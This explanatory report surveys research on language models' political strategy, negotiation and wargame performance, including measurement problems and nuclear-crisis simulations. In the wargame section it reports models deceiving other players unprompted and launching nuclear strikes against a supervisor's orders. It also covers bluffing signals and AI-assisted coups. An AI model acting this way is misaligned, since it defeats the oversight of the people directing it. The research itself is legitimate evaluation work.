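# Evidence on language models' competence at political strategy, negotiation and crisis planning

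## What counts as strategic competence in a language model, and how is it tested?

Strategic competence is the ability to choose actions that advance a goal when other actors respond to those actions. In recent years researchers have begun to test whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have this ability. They have had models command armies in board games, lead fictional governments through nuclear crises and haggle over prices. They have also asked models to forecast political events and survey answers, and tested whether people do better with a model as an adviser.

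Strategic competence involves several skills, and a language model, like a person, can be good at some and hopeless at others. This is why so many different tests exist. For example, a finance minister in a coalition government might want to cut farm subsidies, while the leader of the junior party, which relies on rural voters, threatens to bring the government down unless the minister drops the cut. The minister has to judge whether the leader means it and how the other parties would behave if the government fell. The minister must then decide whether to stand firm, give way, offer something else or try to split the rebels, before bargaining over terms and persuading voters to accept the result.

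One reason to test models' strategic competence is that governments are already exploring their use for analysis, planning and decision support in military and diplomatic settings, according to *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026). Another is fear of misuse. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists political strategy as a dangerous capability, alongside cyber-offence and weapons acquisition. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, April 2025) argues that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could use its help, including strategic planning, to seize power. How serious that risk is depends partly on how good the AI's advice is, which researchers can try to measure.

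### Models, agents and scaffolds

Developers train a language model to predict text, and then train it further to follow instructions and reason. By itself, such a model takes in text and returns text. It responds to the minister's problem by writing a memo and does nothing further.

An agent is a language model set up to take a series of actions by itself. According to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agent can also plan towards goals, adapt during tasks with several uncertain steps, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent working for the minister might write to the rebels' staff, read the replies and change the offer overnight.

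A scaffold turns the model into an agent. It consists of the prompts and software around the model that track the situation and structure its planning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for an agent's tools, such as memory and a web browser, and the code that connects them to the model. The minister's scaffold might keep a file on what each party has promised, feed in the morning's news, and require the model to forecast the rebels' reaction before any decision.

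Every score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold. In *TextCraft*, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) set 18 models against one another in a text-only game of economy and combat. Before the tournament, they ran preliminary matches to find how much reasoning suited each model and whether it played better when it could keep notes between turns. Only three of the 18 played better with notes. Their ranking compares models at the best settings they found, not at equal cost.

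A model's answers in a chat window also may not show how an agent built on it would behave. For example, a model that recommends compromise when asked about a negotiation might not compromise when conducting one. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls the assumption that chat answers carry over to agents "scaffold-generalization" and gives reasons to doubt it: an agent differs from the chat model in its inputs, possible outputs, interactions with the environment and internal processing. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary, and the question is open.

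### What the ability consists of

Definitions of strategic competence vary in breadth. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats strategic reasoning as the ability to anticipate a counterpart's behaviour and foresee its possible next actions, which covers little more than the minister's guess about the rebel leader. Shevlane and colleagues define political strategy far more broadly, as the social modelling and planning an actor needs to gain and exercise political influence, in scenarios with multiple actors and a rich social context. Oddly, their example of a model with this capability is one that scores highly in forecasting competitions about world affairs, even though a good forecaster may be bad at planning.

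Research on chess breaks strategic reasoning down more finely. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) sorts 84 families of chess studies by which of nine stages they examine: keeping track of the position, assessing it, generating candidate moves, calculating what follows, planning further ahead, weighing trade-offs, choosing a move, explaining it, and reflecting on one's own errors and confidence. Most of the work concerns assessment, evaluation and the choice of move, and much less examines explicit planning. Ciancarini and Pareschi do not count a strong move as evidence of planning, because a player may find one without any long-range plan, and they warn that a fluent explanation may have no connection with the process that produced the move. The same caution applies to a memo for the minister, since sound advice with a persuasive rationale could come from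 an analysis of this coalition or from newspaper columns about other coalitions in the model's training data.

Suppose the minister values a budget with the cut intact at 10, a budget without it at 6, and the fall of the government at 0. Standing firm brings 10 if the rebel leader is bluffing and 0 if the threat is real, while giving way brings 6 in either case. If p is the probability that the leader is bluffing, standing firm is worth 10p on average, so the minister should stand firm when p is above 0.6. A competent strategist has to estimate p roughly correctly and then act on that estimate, and a model may be able to do only one of these.

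Political moves affect later ones. Giving way today teaches the junior party that threats work, which makes next year's budget harder. Game theorists therefore score a whole course of play. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of ten games for models that read images as well as text, uses the standard formula, in which each player tries to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ. Here rₜ is the player's reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. Each player's expected rewards depend on everyone's behaviour, so the best strategy for one player generally changes with the strategies of the others.

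### Competence and disposition

Strategic competence is distinct from disposition, meaning a tendency toward aggressive or peaceful actions, and a single move rarely tells them apart. A model that plays the minister and gives way may have inferred that the threat was probably real, or it may give way to everybody. If it always gives way, it will look shrewd whenever p is below 0.6 and foolish whenever p is above. Shevlane and colleagues make the same distinction for safety testing in general, and want developers to evaluate both what a model can do and what it tends to do.

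This distinction is easy to miss in AI wargame studies, because escalation (a move to a more intense or dangerous level of conflict) looks like an error and restraint looks like good judgment. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a game in which two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called oranium. In each round, both choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and if it goes to level 10, it destroys Beta and wins. Launching is therefore a winning move under the rules, even though it is monstrous by any ordinary standard. A model that stays at level 2 throughout may be holding back on principle, or may have failed to see that it could win.

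The experiment is a good test of disposition because the researchers varied only the language of the prompt. The best move is the same in Japanese as in any other language, so if a model launches in one language and holds back in another, strategic skill can hardly explain the difference, unless the model understands one of the languages less well. A test of competence should instead vary the stakes or the opponent so that the best move changes, and check whether the model's choice changes with it.

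*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models in simulated nuclear crises, some with a deadline and some without. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games and won three-quarters of those with a deadline. Twelve games against rival models are limited evidence, but a simple lack of skill would not easily explain the reversal. In a popular account of the work, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne attributes the losses to passivity, saying that opponents learned how far GPT-5.2 would match their escalation and then went further. Playing peacefully was poor strategy given the goal of the game, though whether anyone should want a model that plays such a game well is a separate question.

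### Player, adviser and predictor

A model could have any of three roles in the minister's crisis, and success in one is weak evidence that it would succeed in the others. As a player, it makes the moves itself. As an adviser, it recommends moves to a person, who decides. As a predictor, it only estimates what others will do, such as whether the rebels will walk out or how farmers will vote.

A model can predict other players' moves well and still play badly, because a forecast only helps a player who acts on it. VS-Bench scores prediction of other players' next actions separately from results in play. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open-weight models, whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical tools, to estimate something hidden in the game, such as the opponent's strategy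 or cards, from each model's internal state. Acting optimally on those estimates would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games, so the models' internal states usually contained enough information for better play. However, the information a probe finds may not be a belief the model uses. Understanding the state of the game doesn't guarantee good play either. In TextCraft, the nine models quizzed on the state of the game all answered at least 96% of the quiz correctly, but the best of them won 96 of 100 games and the worst won 4.

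The value of a model's advice depends partly on whether people follow it. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, with a different form of AI help in each game: an advisor that volunteered recommendations, a coach that gave feedback when asked, or a delegate that bargained on the person's behalf. The AI's proposals created more joint gain than people's own proposals. But only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains, because people using the advisor or the coach edited, overrode or ignored its suggestions.

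Advice also has to suit the person or system that receives it. Artiles and colleagues had a stronger model write a strategy handbook for one of the weakest models in their tournament. The weak model won no games against a mid-ranked opponent with a handbook written from the rules alone, but won half with handbooks that the stronger model wrote after studying the weak model's past games. Artiles and colleagues suspect that the rules-only advice was too hedged to use. For instance, it recommended expanding "only when rich and secure" and left the weak model to judge when that was.

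It is no safer to infer that a model that advises well would also play well. A model that would lose if it ran the talks itself might still help a minister by pointing out a small party that everyone had forgotten. Ciancarini and Pareschi observe that even a clear improvement in people's results does not establish synergy between person and machine, because the model might have done better alone. Pozniak and Sania therefore recommend comparing people alone, models alone and the two together wherever possible.

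### The kinds of test

In games with fixed rules, players choose from a limited set of moves and a formula determines their scores. In Payne's earlier work with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 points, and the cooperator gets none.

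A wargame is a structured simulation of a conflict or crisis in which players make decisions and see the consequences. The definition in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) mentions only human players, though models now often play too. It also allows for wargames that have nothing to do with war, such as one about the minister's revolt. Rigid wargames have predefined options, while free-play games let participants attempt anything they can describe. Free play needs adjudication, in which a person or program decides what happens after the players have moved. Some wargames are used to analyse a problem and others to train the players.

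| Kind of test | What researchers score | What a good result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Game with fixed rules | Wins or points | Skill at that game, against those opponents |
| Wargame | Choices in a simulated crisis and their consequences | How a model behaves and adapts under pressure; skill as well, if the goal is clear and the adjudication sound |
| Scored negotiation | Gains beyond each side's walk-away value (what it gets if there is no deal), and how the sides divide them | Ability to enlarge a deal and to claim a share of it |
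| Prediction against surveys or events | Match between the forecast and the real answers or outcome | Accurate judgment about people or events, but not skill in choosing moves |
| Expert rating | Specialists' marks for a plan, memo or argument | Work that professionals find sound, whether or not it would succeed |
| Randomized experiment on assisted people | Difference in results between people with AI help and a control group | Whether the help improves human performance on that task |

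One study can combine several of these measurements. In each turn of Payne's crisis simulation, the model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's next action, and then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. A single run therefore records the model's predictions, moves and bluffs.

Tests of the adviser role can use real political documents instead of invented scenarios. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares the reasoning of six models with the explanatory memoranda for Romanian bills. Agreement with a memorandum shows that a model can reconstruct the case legislators made in public, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have advised them on how to get the bill passed.

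Direct tests of statecraft are rare. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, of work published between 2018 and April 2026, and found 12 papers that evaluate AI on it. Five deal with real-world statecraft, and seven use stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy and Civilization-style computer games. They could not screen classified evaluations, which governments or their suppliers may well run. Most of the relevant public evidence comes from related tasks such as generic bargaining and strategy games, where performance is easier to score.

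## Why is good political strategy so hard to measure?

If the finance minister stands firm on farm subsidies, the rebel leader backs down and the budget passes with the cut intact, whoever advised standing firm will look shrewd. But given the payoffs in the example, standing firm was the better choice only if the chance that the rebel leader was bluffing was above 60%. If the chance was 30%, the advice was bad and the minister got lucky. The advice was good if the chance was 80%, even though it carried a one-in-five risk of bringing down the government. The crisis happens only once, so nobody finds out what the chance was.

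To score a judgment, researchers need ground truth, a trusted record of the right answer or real outcome. Political strategists get few results, often years late, and people argue about what the results mean, whereas a chess program can play a million games and get a clear result after each one.

### What a single outcome leaves open

In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, Friedman and Zeckhauser compare foreign policy with poker. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but their winnings are easy to count and, over enough hands, reflect their skill. Even in poker, a simple success rate would not be an adequate measure of skill, because it ignores the stakes. In their example, someone who always picks a lottery with a 60% chance of paying $10 over one with a 20% chance of paying $100 will win three times as often but earn less than a third as much on average.

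There is no agreed way to convert political outcomes into dollars. President Carter failed to rescue the American hostages in Iran but mediated the Camp David Accords, and how much weight each gets in an overall score depends on the evaluator's values. Politicians may also hide their goals. If the minister's real aim is to become prime minister, dropping the cut might win the junior party's support for that bid, and an evaluator who looks only at the budget would mistake a clever move for a surrender.

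No one can observe what would have happened under a different strategy. Critics have attacked President Johnson's decision to send combat troops to Vietnam more than almost any other in American military history. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that proving it incompetent would still require at least four estimates: the chance that escalation would save South Vietnam, the cost of the war, the chance that a communist victory would set off uprisings elsewhere, and the cost of those uprisings. None of these can be established precisely. Clear blunders, such as the badly written orders behind the Charge of the Light Brigade, are rare. A failure may also be poor evidence that the plan was bad, since Betts, in *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, rates the prospects of successfully implementing any particular strategy as weak at best.

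Some political outcomes take decades to become known. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. A language model tested over 25 years would be obsolete long before its last forecasts could be scored.

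Past cases are also an uncertain guide, even when there are many of them, because opponents learn. Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), point out that people keep adapting to one another's attempts to predict them. Their example is an Egyptian in Cairo who wants to join a protest but will be safe only if many others go, and so has to guess whether they will. The soldiers are making similar guesses about who has the upper hand. A tactic that worked in the last uprising may fail in the next because everyone has studied it.

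The public record of political decisions is also incomplete. Outsiders know about President Obama's deliberations before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound from journalists and participants' memoirs. President Sadat of Egypt kept early planning for the 1973 war from his own National Defense Council, knowing that his security team thought the idea infeasible. Election campaigns run many experiments on their messages and keep most of the results private. An evaluator who works from public documents may therefore be grading a model against a selective account of events.

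### How many cases would a fair test need?

With enough cases, luck averages out. Suppose that campaigns with ordinary advice win half of their contests, and that a new adviser raises the chance to 55%. Many candidates would pay a fortune for that. To detect it, researchers could take a large number of evenly matched contests and toss a coin in each to decide whether one campaign gets the adviser. They might want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size if it is real (the test's power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if the adviser makes no difference (the significance level). A standard approximation for the number of cases in each group is:

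n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances of winning without and with the adviser. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the term in square brackets is the chance variation in the two groups. With p₁ at 0.50 and p₂ at 0.55, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 cases in each group and 3,120 in all.

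The United States had held only 60 presidential elections by the end of 2024. At one every four years, a trial of 3,120 elections would take more than 12,000 years. The House of Representatives has 435 seats up for election every two years, but most are safe for one party, so no adviser could raise a candidate's chance of winning them from 50% to 55%. If 40 races in each election year were evenly matched, the trial would take about 156 years. A trial using international crises would take 260 years at one crisis a month, and no two crises would be much alike.

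Large effects are far easier to detect, because the formula for sample size divides by the square of the difference. An adviser who raised the chance of winning from 50% to 70% would need only about 90 cases in each group. A couple of hundred contests could therefore be enough to detect an AI with an effect that large, but would be too few to detect a modest but valuable edge.

Election forecasters have the same problem, even though their predictions are public. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long a skilled forecaster would need to have a 95% chance of building a better record than a pundit who guesses by flipping a coin. That standard is looser than the one in the trial above. A forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly would need 24 elections, or 96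 years, and one who calls 55% correctly would need 559 elections, or 2,236 years.

It is tempting to count each state as a separate test. But if polls miss the same kind of voter everywhere, a forecaster will be wrong in many states at once. Grimmer and colleagues show the effect with a simplified formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy:

Variance = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

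When results in the same election are correlated, adding contests reduces only part of the variance of their average. The rest shrinks only with more elections. If the correlation were 0.2, 51 contests on one day would provide less information than five independent ones.

An AI adviser's record has the same weakness. If it advised 50 candidates of one party in a year when that party did well, its record would look excellent even if its advice made no difference. A trial that assigned strategists to campaigns by coin toss would remove much of this problem, since a national swing would help or hurt both groups, but hundreds of campaigns would have to agree to take part.

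### Why experts are a weak substitute

When outcomes are so scarce, evaluators often ask professionals to mark a model's work instead. Those marks are only as good as the professionals' judgment, which researchers have been able to check on at least one political task. For *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (PNAS, 2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues collected 172 written messages about 21 issues, including student debt, border security and the legalisation of marijuana. These were real messages from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One, from a group that wants to legalise marijuana, cited a Gallup poll in which 66% of people agreed.

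According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), researchers began by randomly assigning 23,167 people to see either messages on three issues or no messages, and then asked everyone's opinion on the issues. They compared the groups to estimate each message's treatment effect, the average change in opinion it caused. This part of the study produced 67,215 observations, each pairing one respondent with one message.

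Broockman and colleagues asked 1,524 political practitioners, who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, to predict how well the messages would work, and put the same question to 21,247 members of the public. About 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages. The practitioners made 22,763 predictions and the public 63,442, and both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople generally overestimated the messages' effects. Once the researchers adjusted for that, the practitioners were not meaningfully better than laypeople. Practitioners with long experience or self-declared expertise on the issue did no better than other practitioners.

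The professionals' low score is strong evidence against using a consultant's opinion to grade a model's campaign messages. But predicting how one written message will change survey answers is a small part of a consultant's work, and a professional who can't do it may still know which voters to visit or when to attack. If most messages have similar effects, ranking them is hard for anyone. Because the professionals scored low, a model could beat them at this task and still be poor at it.

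*Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive*, also in PNAS, compared the two groups' forecasts of which interventions would work. Practitioners were better at identifying the interventions that would work, and academics were better at identifying those that wouldn't. An evaluator who recruits only one kind of expert may therefore repeat that group's mistakes.

The best-known evidence on experts in world politics comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose project ran for almost 20 years. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, participants typically rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The 284 experts had made about 29,000 predictions by the time Tetlock published the results in 2005. Gardner and Tetlock write in their essay that the average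 expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many sources and doubted themselves did better than those who applied one big idea to everything, but formal statistical models did better than all of them.

People often overstate the study by citing it as proof that political expertise is worthless. Some people do have measurable political foresight, although a job title is a poor way to find them. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the study had no public winners and losers, and that Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part. A later tournament, which the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013, rewarded accuracy on more than 200 questions about matters such as oil prices and changes of leadership in Russia and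 Zimbabwe. Tetlock's team won. It had put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite groups, and they kept their lead the following year, which would be unlikely if they had only been lucky.

Experts might instead mark the reasoning, checking whether a memo considers several options, weighs the trade-offs and takes dissent seriously. However, Friedman and Zeckhauser doubt that a careful procedure reliably produces better decisions. They cite Sadat, who overrode most of his advisers and attacked Israel in 1973 on the hunch that capturing a little territory would open the way to negotiations. His critics call the attack a reckless gamble and his admirers see it as evidence of great leadership, but a marking scheme that rewards good procedure would have given him a failing mark whichever side is right.

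They propose scoring what they call relative foresight, meaning how well a decision-maker predicts the results of a choice compared with others who have similar information. The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Before the bin Laden raid, Obama put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 50%, while most of the estimates he heard were around 70% or 80%. Since bin Laden was there, Obama's score is (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25, and an adviser who said 75% gets about 0.06, which is better. It matters that people are compared on the same question because some questions are easier than others. For example, a weather forecaster in the Atacama Desert will get excellent Brier scores by predicting no rain.

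Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that one case proves very little. Still, the method suits language models well, because researchers can give a model and a group of human advisers the same briefing and ask them the same questions. The method can show who has better foresight, but not whether the raid was worth a diplomatic crisis with Pakistan.

### Why replaying history gives the answers away

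Contamination makes it hard to test a model by putting it in a past leader's position and seeing what it recommends, even though history offers thousands of decisions with known outcomes. Contamination occurs when a test's answers, or later history, are in the model's training data. For example, a model playing President Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis was trained on many accounts of how the crisis ended. Its recommendation of a naval blockade may come from reasoning about the situation, or from accounts that Kennedy ordered one and the crisis ended without nuclear war.

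According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a language model to forget what happened after a given day does not work, because models can't reliably tell which parts of their knowledge date from after that day. Changing the names and places may help, but a model could well recognise the Cuban Missile Crisis from a description of a superpower that discovers missiles on a nearby island.

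The choice of questions can also introduce hindsight. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question had been resolved by 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published set of test questions, at least 3.8% concerned events that had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason. Questions written after the events from news reports are worse, because news reports mostly describe things that happened. On one such set, even weak statistical classifiers scored above 80%.

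Search tools also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to dates before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date had no special link with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. One likely cause is that current search engines rank old pages by what later became important.

The best solution is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. It is quicker to ask about events after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data supposedly ends, but stated cutoffs are unreliable. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of their November meeting.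 This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody later adds news to its standing instructions and it cannot look up the answer.

Tests of this kind prevent the model from remembering the outcome, but other problems remain. A model with access to prediction markets can copy the human forecasts there and appear to match human skill. A model can also score well by gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who assumes one candidate will win the next presidential election and answers every question about 2025 accordingly. A hundred questions about American politics may depend on that one event, so half the time this forecaster beats an honest one who spreads the probabilities.

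When the task is strategy, even a clean test on a new crisis shows only the result of what the government actually did. If the model recommended something else, nobody will ever know how that would have gone.

### When another AI does the marking

Researchers often have a language model mark the answers, since it can grade thousands of memos overnight at little cost. But AI judges have well-known biases towards longer answers and towards text that they or a closely related model wrote, and their verdict on a pair of answers can change when the order is reversed. Familiarity may explain part of the preference for their own writing, because it is the kind of text to which they assign a high probability.

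Rewarding length is a problem when judging strategic advice, because a long memo can cover every contingency and commit to nothing. The hedged handbook in TextCraft, for example, did not win its reader a single game. Researchers can limit judges' biases by showing each pair of answers in both orders, comparing answers of equal length and using judges from several developers. Removing the model's name helps less, because judges may still recognize its style.

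Checking the judge is the harder problem. In mathematics, researchers can test the judge on problems with known answers. In politics, they usually compare its scores with those of human experts, so a judge that matches campaign professionals' ratings of persuasive messages will also reproduce their mistakes. In wargames, a model may also decide what happens after each move. If that model tends to treat sanctions as effective, a player built on the same model probably will too, and it will do well because the game follows its assumptions.

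### What each substitute leaves out

| Substitute for ground truth | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Score in a game with fixed rules | Moves that the rules don't allow for, and arguments over what counts as winning; whether the skill carries over to politics is a separate question |
| Survey experiment on a message | The other side's reply, and whether anyone votes differently |
| Accuracy of forecasts | Which action to take, and what each outcome is worth |
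| Foresight compared with other advisers | The same, and whether the whole group was badly wrong |
| Match with a past leader's successful decision | Better options that the leader never tried, and the part that luck played |
| Experts' marks | Whether the plan would work |
| An AI judge's marks | Whether the plan would work, and whether a person who knows the field would even find it sound |

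## What do language models do in simulated international crises?

Researchers can run an invented crisis hundreds of times with language models playing the leaders, and record every choice. This solves the shortage of cases, but there is still no agreed answer to how a fictional president should respond to an invasion. Most of these experiments therefore show what models tend to do. Evidence about the quality of their judgment comes mainly from the few cases where a model made a forecast that proved right or wrong, or faced an opponent who could beat it.

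### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight invented countries, with copies of the same model running all eight in each game. The countries had simplified versions of real nations' histories and goals, so some wanted to overturn the world order and others to keep it. Each game lasted 14 turns, and each turn represented one day. On each turn, a country could send messages and take about three of 27 possible actions, which ranged from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then decided what the moves had led to and wrote a summary.

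The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each played ten games that began in peace, ten that began after an invasion and ten that began after a cyberattack.

To compare games, Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave an action at level x a score of 2ˣ − 4. A peace gesture at level 1 scores −2, a show of force at level 3 scores 4, and a nuclear strike at level 6 scores 60. Every model's average score was positive from the first turn, and every model built up its armed forces even when the game began in peace. Scores also jumped without warning, sometimes by more than half in a single turn. Violence was much rarer. From a peaceful start, GPT-4 never took a violent action, and nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of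 the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat and 7% of those of GPT-4-Base, which once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

The finding that every model escalated is less alarming than it sounds, because a country that makes one peace gesture and one show of force already has a positive escalation score, and most of the increases between the start and end of the games were not statistically significant. Rivera and colleagues point out that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, but this one had no human players. It also had no way to win, so it can't show whether arming a country was foolish or prudent. The results describe the tendencies of models from 2023.

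Later models did not obviously behave better, and stronger reasoning did not remove the risk of dangerous behaviour. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises 2025 experiments by Xu and colleagues (not the team behind VS-Bench) on 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering. In simulations, models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and even launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

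In a second experiment from 2024, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame. Teams advise the American president as a US carrier group meets a large number of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. They first recommend rules of engagement, including whether to use a new AI-controlled weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of their advice, it misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the teams recommend a response. There are 21 possible actions across the two moves. The first published version had 107 experts in 21 teams and two models. The latest has 214 experts in 48 teams and three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o).

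A single model played a whole team of six, writing out the members' discussion before choosing the team's actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates that were not statistically significantly different from the experts', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was the least capable of the three, so matching the experts' choices was evidently not a sign of greater skill.

The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices but not in others. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets, and after the misfire all three more often called for a surge in defence production. Payne's later summary of the study, that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, is therefore too simple.

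Two of the findings bear on judgment. The president gave the teams three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. Adding these priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels. That looks like a blunder, although a team that put the first priority far above the third could defend it. The second finding is harder to excuse. When Lamparth and colleagues told the models that every team member was a strict pacifist, or that every member was an aggressive sociopath, the teams' choices did not change significantly. The simulated members also hardly ever disagreed with one another. A strategist has to anticipate how different people will act, and these models could not do so even when told the people's personalities.

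The experiment cannot say whether the experts or the models gave better advice, because the researchers designed the game to have no best action.

### A tournament with winners and losers

Payne's nuclear crisis tournament comes closer to a test of competence, because the models played against each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

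In each turn, a model assesses the crisis, makes a forecast, and then chooses a public signal and a private action. Its output from each step goes into the prompt for the next. The assessment covers how closely the opponent's actions have matched its statements and how accurate the model's own forecasts have been. The model also gives its confidence in each forecast and explains its choice of action. Both sides complete these steps without seeing the other's choice for that turn.

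The actions form a ladder of 30 rungs, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each rung a number that the models did not see: 0 for returning to pre-crisis positions, 20 for limited sanctions, 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 450 for a single tactical nuclear strike, 850 for a threat to destroy major cities, and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. When the actions are revealed, the side on the higher rung generally gains territory in proportion to the gap. A side that gets five points ahead on territory wins outright.

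In nine games the players had up to 40 turns and no other time limit. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended games won against rivals | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Deadline games won against rivals | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average forecast error, in ladder points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
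| Actions within 50 points of the model's own signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which the model reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |

Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against rivals, all of them games with a deadline. If those wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, that would happen only about 3% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 3% for Claude's opposite pattern. So the reversal is probably real. It is less certain that the deadline itself caused it, because the scenarios with deadlines also describe more desperate situations. In one, the models are told that the side that strikes first will probably survive and the side that hesitates will not. In another, defeat means prison or execution for the leadership. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate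 the two influences.

In one game, a race to control mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 launched a limited nuclear strike on the last turn and won. Its reasoning was that it was behind, that it would have no later turn in which to recover, and that a strike was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat. This was good strategy within the game, since an opponent cannot retaliate after the last turn. In a real crisis, the opponent could still retaliate after the strike.

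These wins show skill at a contest that rewards outbidding the opponent, and all the opponents were other language models.

### How well the models read each other

The forecasts are better evidence of judgment than the wins, because each one can be checked immediately against what the opponent did. Claude's were the most accurate and showed almost no bias. Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression by 55 points on average. GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43 points, which means that it lost open-ended games partly because it repeatedly predicted restraint that its opponents didn't show, as well as because of its peaceful disposition.

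The average errors are hard to interpret, however, because the rungs are unevenly spaced. Everything from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war lies between 3 and 100, whereas neighbouring nuclear rungs can be 150 points apart. A model that predicts limited sanctions when the opponent is about to start shelling the border is only 40 points out, and Payne's measure counts that as accurate. A model that correctly expects a nuclear attack but picks the next rung up can be wrong by three times as much. It would help to know how a simple rule that always predicts a repeat of the last move would have scored, since rules of that kind did slightly better than the average expert in Tetlock's study.

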